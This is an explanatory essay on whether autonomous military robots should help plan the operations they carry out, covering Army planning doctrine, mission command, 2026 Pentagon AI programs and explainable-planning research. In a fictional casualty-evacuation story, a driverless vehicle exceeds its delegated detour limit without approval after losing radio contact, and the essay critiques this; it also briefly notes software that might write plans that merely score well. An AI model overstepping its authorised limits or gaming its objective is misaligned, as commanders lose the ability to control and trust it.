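# Should autonomous military units help plan the operations they carry out?

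## What autonomous units are and how operations are planned

Autonomous military units are robotic vehicles, drones or groups of them that can carry out a mission without step-by-step human control. Armed forces have begun to buy them, mostly for missions that a headquarters plans entirely and the machines then carry out. Whether the machines should also help plan these missions is a newer question.

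A battalion staff orders a ground robot to carry ammunition and water to a forward platoon before dawn. The staff chose the road from drone photographs taken two days earlier. The robot drove part of that road last night, and its lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) recorded a collapsed wall across both lanes, but nobody at headquarters asked for the record. The robot may now halt at the wall, detour through streets where another unit is about to fire, or call for instructions over a radio link that the enemy is jamming. Each of these problems arises because the staff planned the route without information the robot already had.

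The case is hypothetical, but such machines nearly exist. *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026) reports that the Army has picked six companies to supply robots for resupply and casualty evacuation near the front, with an assessment by an Army unit due in early 2027.

### Units and planning software

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) treats autonomy as a spectrum and notes that there is no accepted test for when a weapon counts as fully autonomous. The most cited definition, from a 2023 Pentagon directive, covers systems that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. "Autonomous unit" is a wider term that includes an unarmed supply robot that finds its own way between two points, but not a drone that a pilot steers over a video link. Armies still operate most of their robots by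 remote control, as Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) describes a way of working in which each drone needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks.

Delivery figures for unmanned systems therefore don't show how many are autonomous. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) counts more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 unmanned surface and underwater vessels that went to US Central Command in 2026, but these totals don't show how many could finish a mission with the operator's link cut.

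Planning software drafts or compares plans for a headquarters but does not carry them out. It has no sensors of its own, so it relies on people and databases for information about the ground. An autonomous unit has much narrower information, but that information may be much more recent. Its computer stores the battery level, the condition of the tracks, and what the sensors recorded at a given place and time. This is its local knowledge, meaning the information a unit has about its own condition and surroundings that headquarters does not. Planning software and autonomous units are easy to confuse because the same kind of language model can run in both. The distinction matters for evidence because most experiments on machine planning have tested software or simulated agents, and a program's good plan in a headquarters exercise is not evidence of how a robot would perform when it must drive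 the route.

### From mission to execution

The US Army's full planning method is the military decision-making process. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision Making Process (MDMP)*, an extract from a commercial handbook for staff officers, lists its seven steps as receiving the mission, analyzing it, developing courses of action (candidate plans for achieving the mission), analyzing them by war-gaming, comparing them, approving one and producing orders. The backbrief, the rehearsal and the inevitable replanning come after the orders.

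When the staff receives a mission, it collects maps, orders from higher headquarters and its running estimates. War on the Rocks, a defence journal, describes the running estimate as how a staff section turns raw information into judgement that a commander can use. The robot could contribute data on its charge, load limit, faults and last few journeys. A vehicle can send most of that automatically, and hardly anyone would call sending it planning.

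In mission analysis, the staff works out what the task requires, what limits apply and what it has to assume, for example that the road is open. The lidar record would help most at this stage, because no part of the plan depends on the mistaken assumption yet. The record would need a time and place, and also a confidence estimate, since thick smoke or tall grass can look solid to a lidar.

Next the staff drafts several courses of action. The robot's software could rule out any that exceed the robot's range or include slopes too steep for it to climb, or it could propose a route. That route would probably account well for slopes but poorly for nearly everything else. Unless someone enters the information, the software's data won't include the engineers' plan to blow the bridge at 3 a.m. or the ambulances' need for the side street.

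In war-gaming, the staff tests each candidate plan against the enemy's likely replies, move by move. If an autonomous vehicle will carry out the plan, the staff can run a copy of its software, cut the simulated radio link at the worst moment, and see whether the vehicle goes on, waits or turns back. This tests the same software that will carry out the plan, whereas the staff has to guess how a human lieutenant would act. The result is only as good as the simulated terrain and enemy.

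Planners then compare the surviving plans against criteria such as speed and risk. The robot could estimate travel time and energy use for each plan, with margins of error. People have to make the value judgment of how much a late delivery matters compared with a lost vehicle, and the commander chooses the plan. A unit could at most add an objection at approval, meaning a statement that the plan is flawed, with reasons. An objection does not by itself stop execution.

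Many errors can go unnoticed when orders are written for machines. Breaking Defense quotes a sample command from the Pentagon's guidance to companies, which tells the craft to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". To follow it, the craft need the line's coordinates and a rule for classifying whatever crosses it. Their software could mark any missing information and return the order before anyone relies on it, just as a sergeant would ask what counts as a threat.

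The backbrief follows the order. In it, a subordinate tells the commander how it understands the order and means to carry it out. From the Green Notebook's *Flattening the Decision Cycle in Tactical Units* (2013) recommends that commanders have each subordinate leader identify three decisions they will have to make during the operation and talk them through at the backbrief. A robot might instead present a map showing its intended route, the points where it would have to choose, and its default at each point if the link fails. The rehearsal checks the same material with everyone moving. The supply robot could do a trial run over similar ground, which might reveal a timing clash with a neighbouring unit.

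When the robot reaches the wall, its plan may have to change. The Army has a shorter method for changes during execution, called the rapid decision-making and synchronization process. The joint process, as set out for students in the U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy's *Introduction to the Joint Operation Planning Process (JOPP)*, has plan assessment as its last step. Whether the robot may reroute depends on its delegation limits, the bounds within which a unit may change its plan without asking. For example, it might be allowed to leave the road by up to 300 metres and arrive up to forty minutes late, but not to enter the village. The robot takes a detour and reports it if one fits within those limits, and otherwise asks. During planning, somebody has to decide what the robot does if no detour fits and the radio is dead.

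### Commander's intent and mission command

A subordinate told only to "take this road" has no guidance once the road has closed. Armies address this with the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, broad method and desired end state. For the robot, the intent might be to get ammunition to the platoon before it attacks at dawn, using any covered route, and to have the vehicle back under cover by daylight. A driver who knows this can look for another covered route on reaching the wall.

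Intent is the main tool of mission command, in which superiors say what must be achieved and why, and subordinates decide how. Mission command descends from the Prussian *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, trace it to a time when limited communications made it unrealistic to issue explicit orders throughout a battle. Hepworth and colleagues list the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Canada among the countries that endorse it, and NATO has adopted it as an alliance-wide philosophy. The US Army's version has seven principles, according to a news story from Joint Base Langley-Eustis: competence, trust, shared understanding, mission orders, commander's intent, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

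According to the Army doctrine reproduced in The Lightning Press' *Mission Command*, subordinate leaders often understand what is happening in a battle better than their superiors do, and one of the surprises it lists is that "a route may become impassable". If subordinates do know more, a commander who drafts a plan without hearing from them misses information. Marine doctrine, quoted in the Marine Corps Association's *Leadership for a More Educated Corps*, gives every subordinate a duty to offer honest professional opinions "until a commander has reached and stated a decision". The article adds that speaking up is also useful, because a Marine's question may expose a weakness that a change in the order could fix.

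Once the debate over courses of action is finished and the order is out, every commander expects full support rather than further debate, according to the Marine Corps Association's *Leadership Principles for Warfighters*. One reason is that artillery, engineers and neighbouring platoons have all set their timings by the plan, so a subordinate who reopens the argument later puts them at risk even if he is right. The Field Grade Leader's *Support Your Commander* gives another reason, arguing that the subordinate's duty is to execute because the commander answers for everything the unit does or fails to do. This duty covers only lawful orders, and it leaves room for disciplined initiative, which means departing from the letter of a plan to serve its purpose.

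Armies fall short of this ideal. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the US Army's training command, conceded in the Langley-Eustis story that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". Hill and Niemi object to the ideal itself. They want authority to go to whoever understands the situation best in time to act on it, who may be a staff officer far from the fighting. There is also disagreement about whether a machine can be the subordinate in such a relationship at all.

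### Practice in late 2026

In American practice, planning machines and executing machines have so far been developed separately. The best-known planning system is Agent Network, which the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) launched in June 2026. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes software agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Three regional commands, for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, are partners. The department states that the system does not select or strike targets on its own. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that it will recommend courses of action, which makes it part of the planning process. These descriptions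 of its purpose come from the people building it. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that a defence intelligence security official outside the programme was enthusiastic about agents in general, but acknowledged that tracking the performance of every agent is a major challenge.

GenAI.mil is a broader and more ordinary platform that gives the department's workforce access to commercial language models. War on the Rocks reports that it gained a military version of ChatGPT in August 2026 for uses including document-heavy planning and logistics work. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, reports that the department had about 1.5 million AI users in May, up from roughly 80,000 a year earlier. That figure does not separate people who use AI to compare courses of action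 from people who use it to edit memos.

The Army's COA-GPT is closer to the planning steps, since its purpose is to generate and compare courses of action. It remains experimental. The Army took it to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), COA-GPT's programme manager, Amar Marathe, says that communicating intent clearly to machines across a distributed team is still a major scientific hurdle. The team has partly addressed this by letting officers draw on a shared map. Giving a robot a commander's intent and leaving it to work out the rest would require solving the same problem.

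Autonomous units mostly receive tasks. In a Pentagon experiment called Swarm Forge in January 2026, one lead drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks at almost the same time. The contractor, Auterion, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets and left the software to work out how to hit them.

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a prize competition worth up to $100 million, is the official project that comes closest to joining planning and execution. In *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit asks companies for a software layer that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for a mixed fleet. The software has to break that intent into a detailed plan for several vehicles and adapt the plan when links fail, so it does plan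 the fleet's own part. The announcement also calls for the system to explain clearly to the commander what it is doing and why, but it does not provide for the vehicles to influence which course of action the commander adopts. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes the competition as still under way in autumn 2026, with results to follow once it ends.

Scout AI (2026) released a film demonstrating its Fury software on one ground vehicle and several drones in California. By the company's account, Fury took a commander's objective, built a mission plan, submitted it for approval, and then adjusted it as the situation changed. This resembles a backbrief followed by execution within limits. But the account comes from the company's own press release, and the objective was set before the software began.

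The arrangement may not stay as it is for long. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to build and provide robotic capabilities across the US military, as reported in The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Its staff will presumably have to write down how operations that depend on such machines get planned. There are four main answers they could give, and some of them can be combined:

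- People should design the whole operation, and autonomous units should carry out the tasks they receive and report facts.
- Headquarters should draw on a unit's local knowledge, its proposals and its doubts before fixing the plan, while people go on writing the plan and choosing it.
- Commanders should give a unit their intent and its delegation limits, and let it plan its own part of the operation.
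- A unit should be able to object to a flawed order or plan and, in some circumstances, refuse to carry it out.

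## The case for leaving planning to humans

Under the strictest of the four answers, the supply robot drives the route it receives and reports its position, faults and sensor readings, but it does not suggest another road or comment on the staff's choice. It may still steer around a pothole, since that hardly counts as planning an operation.

In May 2026, the US Army tested a vehicle in Morocco that works roughly this way, Overland AI's driverless off-road ULTRA. According to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), a remote operator clicks on a destination and the ULTRA finds its own way there around obstacles, while a human fires its machine gun from a distance. An officer at the exercise, who spoke anonymously, wanted computers to keep helping but "would never be comfortable delegating the decision that I hold as an officer".

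### Who holds this view

Few people have argued specifically that autonomous units should leave planning to humans. Most advocates of human planning are officers writing about planning software or humanitarian organisations writing about targeting, so their arguments must be extended to cover a unit such as a supply robot. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, expect machines to speed up observing and acting, but hold that deciding will still require human judgement and professional experience. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, wants AI to remain a tool in planning.

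Humanitarian organisations start from the people an attack might harm. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch joins the campaign Stop Killer Robots in calling for a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is more permissive. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* accepts that decision-support tools may even reduce civilian harm, provided that humans themselves judge whether the attacks they plan are lawful. Neither organisation discusses whether a robot that finds a road blocked may suggest another, and neither position would obviously forbid it.

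Human Rights Watch also wants meaningful human control over every system that armed forces use in operations, which means that humans keep enough understanding and power to intervene in what a weapon system does. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives a more exact version. It says humans must make all moral decisions, defined as those that affect human values such as safety or privacy, and must have enough time and information to make them. Machines may only carry out moral decisions, not make them. A guided torpedo only carries one out, whereas an unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise anything it classifies as a threat has some freedom to interpret its orders. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that only expert judgement can place the boundary between the two.

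Someone can support meaningful human control and still let machines help with planning. Van Diggelen and colleagues themselves list analyzing courses of action among the tasks that a machine may share with a human. Meaningful human control is a reason to leave all planning to people only if nearly every planning choice is a moral one.

### Who decides which risks are acceptable

Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, comes close to saying that planning should be left to humans, at least for large campaigns. He is a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, where the staff used language models to draft descriptions of the command's role. Every draft was tidy but failed somewhere, usually because it made one of the command's jobs subordinate to another. The planners eventually recommended that the commander accept three separate roles instead of seeking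 a single frame. Denzel credits the software with exposing the problem quickly, but he thinks more analysis could never have solved it, because priority "is not discovered in the data, but asserted by an authority".

The supply robot raises the same problem on a small scale. Suppose its software finds a route that takes 40 minutes with a 10 per cent chance of losing the vehicle, and another that takes 70 minutes with a 2 per cent chance. To rank them, the software has to weigh delay against loss. If a lost vehicle counts as V minutes of delay, the expected delay is 40 + 0.10V for the fast route and 70 + 0.02V for the slow one, so the slow route is better once V exceeds 375. No sensor can measure V, because it depends on how badly the platoon needs the ammunition. If the commander doesn't set it, the software uses a value already chosen by an engineer at the company that wrote it. The Institute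 for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* describes how authority spreads in this way among designers, commanders and operators.

This is a good argument against a robot that sends headquarters a single recommended road, but it is much weaker against one that sends both roads with their times and risks and lets the commander rank them. Some value judgements would still be built into the search, such as a rule that discards every route above a 5 per cent risk before anyone sees the list, but a commander can set that threshold too.

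A US Army brigade drew its own line between staff work and command during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on the staff of the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade, wrote an account of it for the Modern War Institute at West Point. It concerns planning software, not autonomous units. The staff used the software for five jobs:

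- It extracted tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order, which helped the brigade send its battalions a warning order within an hour.
- It produced structured drafts for mission analysis, which officers then corrected.
- It turned speech into orders. The lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, and half an hour later the staff had a first draft in the correct format.
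- Once the staff had settled the scheme of manoeuvre, it drafted the supporting timelines and matrices.
- It generated awkward questions for the staff, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through thirty minutes early.

The brigade produced three full orders this way, in about 23 hours each. But the staff did not use the software to develop courses of action. The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer built the concepts by hand at the map. The staff also did not let the software determine the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorise fires, accept risk or sign orders. The captains argue that developing a course of action takes tactical imagination, a feel for terrain and enemy, and knowledge of how much risk the commander will accept. They add that the Army commissions officers to bear command responsibility, and that no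 regulation has to say so.

The account shows that a staff can work fast while people draft the courses of action. It can't show that this made the plans better, because the staff never had the software draft alternatives for comparison. The captains also allow software to do more than the strict position does. If software may work out what happens when the attack runs early, it is hard to see why a robot may not work out what happens when the road is blocked.

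### Context that a unit does not sense

A plan also depends on things that no vehicle can detect, such as a promise to a village elder or an ally's nervousness about crossing a border. Gallitelli cites the Vietnam War as a warning. The Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead, but units inflated the count to please their superiors, and it didn't measure the Viet Cong's determination to keep fighting. He also cites a later study in which only 2 per cent of American commanders had considered the count an effective measure. People designed and falsified that measure, so the episode isn't direct evidence about machines. But it does suggest that planners could overlook the village elder's goodwill, which can't be quantified, when a robot gives them slopes and travel times to the minute.

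*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports a more direct test, from exercises at the US Army War College. In July 2025, students drafted American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack, with help from a system called Donovan that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. The students never mentioned Taiwan, and the software never prompted them to. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. One exercise is thin evidence for so broad a claim, especially with a model that was already dated when the article appeared. The students missed Taiwan too, and it took an experienced facilitator to notice. The exercise is better evidence for involving such a person in planning than for excluding AI.

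Enemies make the problem worse because they try to deceive sensors and keep changing how they fight. The ICRC points out that data from before a conflict can therefore lose its value soon after the conflict begins. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, a 2023 article on the institutional context of military automation, links automation to unmanageable administrative complexity. A staff that had to reconcile proposals from thirty robots, none of which held any information about the village elder, might well plan worse than one that received no proposals.

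Still, the argument from context is about who should judge the whole plan. The robot's record of a collapsed wall can be useful even if its software doesn't represent alliance politics, and the staff can reject a proposed detour for reasons unavailable to the software.

### A check between planner and executor

When one party plans and another executes, each can catch the other's mistakes. Suppose the staff, working from photographs, misses one weak bridge in ten, and so does the robot's software. If their errors are independent, both will miss only one weak bridge in a hundred. If the software chooses the route and then applies the same faulty test when the vehicle arrives, it will miss one in ten. Real errors are rarely independent, so separating the roles helps less than this, but it still helps. A planner that will also carry out the plan may favour whatever is easiest for it to complete,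 and software trained to maximise a score may write plans that merely score well.

The ICRC comes closest to this argument when it warns that, where several decision-support systems feed one process, an error in one can cascade across the whole plan. People can review what the machine proposes, but Wilcox and Metcalf saw such review fail in another War College game. A team asked Donovan for a plan early on, and the plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw thirty minutes into play, and one member still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, though they call their evidence anecdotal.

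The brigade at Fort Polk did better at catching its software's mistakes. The software made up control measures, swapped phase lines and got travel times wrong by thirty to sixty minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors because they treated all output as unchecked. So human review can work, but the captains attribute that to training and discipline, which a tired staff may not have.

Armies don't strictly separate planning from execution even among human soldiers. A platoon leader plans the platoon's part of an attack and then leads it, and the company commander checks the plan at the backbrief. Separating the two roles matters less than having somebody else examine the plan with information that did not come from its author. Limiting a robot to factual reports doesn't guarantee such a check. If its lidar registers smoke as a wall and it reports the road closed, the staff will route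 everyone around an open road, and nobody will drive down it and discover the error.

### Losing the skill to plan

Officers learn to judge plans largely by making them. Wilcox and Metcalf fear that routinely handing this work to machines will erode judgement that takes a career to build. Simonetti and Tripodi expect senior leaders to trust automated advice without question and to bypass the experienced staff who would have challenged it. Leaders who have relied on AI may also struggle to adapt when the network fails, according to the Modern War Institute's *Warfare at the Speed of Thought*. The captains from Fort Polk had used their tools only with good connections and on unclassified material, and they advise brigades to rehearse planning without the tools.

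Officers may not notice the loss, either. Defense One (2026) describes a Princeton paper in which a popular chatbot's default manner made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. The use of AI in military planning is spreading. The United States used it to help plan operations in its war with Iran, including to prioritise targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

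The fear is plausible, but none of these writers presents measurements of officers' planning skill before and after they began to rely on software. A staff could guard against losing this skill by regularly planning by hand, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. The argument applies mainly to software that drafts whole plans, since an officer who reads a robot's note about a wall still has to do the planning.

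### What Dutch soldiers said

Van Diggelen and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried out their ideas with eight soldiers in a project for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. The scenario was an explosion in a block of flats in an invented country. One team searched for victims and another covertly gathered intelligence on possible attackers. Each team had three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots, with the abilities the researchers expected such robots to have in about eight years. The soldiers walked through the mission on a treadmill in virtual reality. A week later they returned for a workshop on the values at stake.

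They said that robots should have a supporting role and that people should remain responsible. They thought human perception and judgement were critical for deciding which casualties to treat first, and they worried that a robot whose cameras sit 70 centimetres off the ground would miss people whom a standing soldier would see. They said soldiers would follow a robot's advice only if they trusted it deeply, and they expected that trust to grow slowly and disappear fast.

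But several of the soldiers did not want to approve the robot's every move, because it meant extra work. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. Participants valued a robot's "professional discretion" and pointed out that missions seldom go as planned, so the robots would need instructions for contingencies. The reactions of eight soldiers to simulated robots can't establish what armies in general want, and the researchers were collecting design requirements, not asking whether robots should help plan. Within these limits, the answers support human authority over the mission but give little support to a robot that only obeys.

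### Planning on false assumptions

The main reply to all four arguments is that people who plan without hearing from the unit may rely on assumptions that the unit's own records contradict. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which deciding in advance gives people more time to think about moral questions, but the further ahead they decide, the less accurate their picture of the situation is. A headquarters that writes the whole plan itself therefore makes nearly all its decisions when its picture is least accurate.

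Simonetti and Tripodi, who want humans to keep making the decisions, also warn against one-way command, in which a headquarters sees its units as chess pieces. They count feedback among the basic features of command and control. Hepworth and colleagues go further and reject one-way command for machines, which they would treat as active members of a team that works within limits set by humans.

A defender of the strict position can answer that it already allows for feedback, because the unit reports facts. The staff would only have needed to ask the supply robot for last night's lidar record. But a night's driving produces far more data than a staff can read, so somebody or something has to pick out what matters. A collapsed wall matters only because the draft plan uses that road. Software that flags the wall has therefore checked the plan against the ground and found a fault in the plan,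 even if its message contains only a location and a time.

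## The case for consulting units before the plan is fixed

Software that can find a fault in a draft route can usually find another route. A headquarters that consults its units asks for both faults and alternative routes before it settles on a plan. The supply robot's software would send a few routes with their times and risks, mark anything the vehicle can't do, and send a backbrief once the order was out. People would still write the plan, and the commander would choose it.

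Human subordinates already contribute before the plan is fixed. The main reason to include machines at that stage is that the staff can easily act on the lidar record during mission analysis, but not once other units have set their timings by the plan.

There is a little evidence about what people with military experience would want from such a machine. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) surveyed twelve employees of their company, Sonalysts, who had worked in military command and control. Three said they would trust an autonomous teammate more if they understood its decision logic, and two said they would if it could signal that a problem was "out of bounds". Hardly any of them had used a sophisticated autonomous system, so their answers are expectations. Hepworth and colleagues also cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow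 in which American military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where humans directed the machines than in one where a machine gave the directions.

### Three routes for a casualty

The fullest account of such a consultation is fictional. Hepworth and colleagues invented a casualty evacuation by a driverless ground vehicle more capable than those now in service. They want officers to command machines through intent, much as they command people.

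A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, hits an armoured vehicle during a battle. A soldier nearby lies unconscious and needs surgery immediately. Anti-aircraft threats rule out a helicopter, and a traditional evacuation would take more soldiers out of the fight, so the commander turns to the ground vehicle. The commander gives it a spoken order to deliver the soldier to surgical care, with priorities and control measures but no route. The vehicle's software responds with three options:

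- An open route is the fastest and carries the highest risk of detection. It could also draw fire onto the rest of the unit.
- A partly covered route under trees carries a moderate risk of detection, but debris and large objects often block it.
- A steep, narrow route hides the vehicle best. It is also slow, and the climb could exhaust the vehicle's energy.

For each route, the software estimates travel time, energy use, task complexity, and the chances of detection and mechanical failure. The commander changes some settings, for example to see how speed affects the risk of detection, and then chooses the covered route.

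The order that follows puts concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure rises above nominal limits. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5 per cent to the total expected travel time, it must "notify me with a recommendation". The vehicle then confirms the mission, the route and the main constraints in a backbrief.

On the way, the dry track throws up more dust than expected. The vehicle slows to stay hidden, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, and reports this to the commander, who agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour that would keep the vehicle under cover adds 7 per cent, so the software sends a message asking for guidance and noting that the casualty is stable and that the detour increases the risk of mechanical trouble.

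The message doesn't get through. The software queues a second message, reporting a communications dead zone and adding that it is "executing immediately to buy back deviation time", and the vehicle takes the detour. The commander finds out when the vehicle is partway along the detour, notes that it has exceeded its risk threshold for the sake of the larger mission, and replies "Detour approved". The vehicle reaches the field hospital.

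### Initiative or a broken limit

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, the kind of decision a commander would expect from a human subordinate. The commander wanted to save the soldier's life, keep the vehicle under cover and avoid delay. Waiting at the tree for a radio link would have served none of these aims. Nobody had programmed the vehicle for this tree, and its software derived the detour from the commander's intent and the constraints.

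But the vehicle also went past a limit, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves describe the detour as originally unapproved. If the 7 per cent comes on top of the earlier slowdown, the journey has grown by 9 or 10 per cent. In its defence, the vehicle did try to send a notification, but reading any order as requiring only that seems too generous to me, since a recommendation is pointless unless somebody has the chance to reject it.

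On a 40-minute drive, the breach from 5 to 7 per cent added only 48 seconds, and few commanders would want to leave a casualty behind to save that time. The rule behind the breach is more worrying. In the story, the vehicle may relax its constraints when it loses its radio link. Such a rule gives a machine the loosest limits where nobody can supervise it, and lets an enemy loosen them deliberately by jamming the link. Hepworth and colleagues give no upper limit for detours in the dead zone, so it is unclear whether the same rule would have allowed one of 30 per cent.

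The later approval doesn't settle the matter either, because by then the vehicle was already on the detour and turning back would have taken more time. The story is invented and ends well, but if the detour had crossed ground that a neighbouring unit was about to shell, the same decision on the same information would have looked like disobedience.

The detour is best understood as a sensible act that the order didn't clearly authorize. The option list had included a warning that debris often blocks the covered route, so a blockage out of radio contact was foreseeable. The backbrief repeated the constraints but didn't cover what the vehicle would do if it met an obstacle and couldn't reach anyone. If that question had come up, the commander could have allowed covered detours of up to 10 per cent when the radio failed, and ordered the vehicle to return to the last point with a signal if it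 needed more. One more exchange before departure would have removed the ambiguity, which is a stronger argument for consultation than the detour itself.

### Finding the difference that matters

When the staff prefers one route and the robot's software proposes another, somebody has to find out why, but comparing all their data would take far too long. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to pick out only the differences that matter. They were dissatisfied with planning software that justified its plans only by its own data, which is little help to a person working from different data.

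The human and the machine each have a model of the task, which describes the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their costs. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as a set of changes to the human's model after which the machine's best plan is also the best one under that model. The software searches for the smallest such set.

Suppose the supply robot's night drive recorded more than the collapsed wall. Shelling has also knocked a hole in each end of a row of courtyards, which opens a new way through. The two models then differ as follows:

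| Route | Staff's model | Robot's model |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 30 minutes | Impassable because of the collapsed wall |
| Courtyards | Impassable | 35 minutes |
| Orchard track | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

The software proposes the courtyard route. For the staff's model to rank that route best too, the software has to send three corrections: the wall on the road and the two holes. The staff would still prefer the road at 30 minutes if they received only the holes, and would choose the orchard track if they received only the wall. The software doesn't need to send the rest of the night's lidar record, such as a fallen lamp post in a street that no one plans to use.

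The orchard track is ten minutes slower, but it needs only one correction. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) presents an algorithm that minimises the number of corrections plus α times how much worse the plan is than the best one, measured here in extra minutes. The orchard track scores 1 + 10α and the courtyards score 3, so the algorithm chooses the track when α is below 0.2. At that value, one more correction counts as much as five more minutes of driving. The designer sets α, so this is another value judgement that could be built into the software without the commander noticing.

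Their own demonstration is close to the blocked-road case. A commander outside a damaged building has an old map and expects a robot to use a passage that rubble now blocks. The robot can clear some rubble on a path close to the expected one and send one correction, or take a quicker route that the collapse opened and send three corrections.

They also tested the trade-off on 27 people, who played the commander in a simulated search and had to judge whether each plan on the map was the best one. An explanation cost them a few points. The results show how expensive it can be for a machine to do only what people expect:

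- The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections.
- Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction.
- Plans that were already the best on the participant's map cost 16 and needed none.

Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was the best one on their own map. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) mentions other studies with maps in which people understood such explanations and considered them necessary. However, the 27 participants never saw a plan that would fail, although the researchers had threatened a heavy penalty for accepting one. The experiment therefore can't show whether such explanations help a commander catch a bad plan.

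That is a serious gap, because the method assumes that the machine's model is right and only adjusts the human's model towards it. If the lidar has registered smoke as a wall, the algorithm will produce a short, clear explanation that persuades the staff to abandon an open road.

The machine also needs the human's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for robots that assist people, because those people can't be expected to supply everything they believe about a task. A headquarters is in a better position because its map, draft order and list of assumptions are all recorded, though the promise to the village elder may not be.

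*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that there may be several smallest explanations, and that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. Suppose the main road has a cracked culvert as well as the collapsed wall. Either fact alone rules the road out, so the software sends only one. If it mentions only the wall, the engineers may spend an hour clearing it and then find that the vehicle still can't cross the culvert. One fact is enough to justify a detour, but anyone who wants to repair the road needs to know both.

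Finally, the standard definition relies on best plans, which may be impossible to find. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* deals with problems that combine discrete choices, such as left or right, with continuous quantities, such as battery charge. No algorithm can find the best plan for every such problem, and the paper questions whether an explanation needs one. For a supply run, it would probably be enough to show that the proposed route works and is better than the one the staff had in mind.

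### Arguing over the assumptions

Argument-based planning allows for either side being wrong. Belesiotis, Rovatsos and Rahwan consider software agents that are trying to agree on a plan but have different beliefs about the world. The researchers think it wasteful to merge all these beliefs first, since most conflicts between them don't affect the plan. Their agents settle only the disagreements that affect whether a concrete proposal would work. Their 2010 paper, *Agreeing on plans through iterated disputes*, develops this into a procedure in which agents challenge a plan's assumptions and answer the challenges until no challenge stands.

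The blocked road could go through such a procedure like this:

1. The staff proposes the main road, on the assumption that it will be open at 4 a.m.
2. The robot's software challenges the assumption with a lidar record of a wall across both lanes at 11 p.m.
3. The staff answers with a report that engineers cleared the road at 1 a.m.
4. The software counters with a record from another vehicle, which met the wall at 2 a.m.

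A claim is accepted if every challenge to it has been rejected. If the exchange ends after the engineers' report, nothing contradicts that report, so the lidar record is rejected and the staff keeps the main road. If the 2 a.m. record arrives and nobody can answer it, the engineers' report is rejected and the lidar record is accepted again. The staff then drops the main road and proposes another route, whose assumptions go through the same test.

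This handles two of the cases that are difficult for model reconciliation. If the lidar has mistaken smoke for a wall, the staff can answer with a new drone photograph and keep its route. If the engineers offer to clear the wall, the unit raises the cracked culvert as its next challenge.

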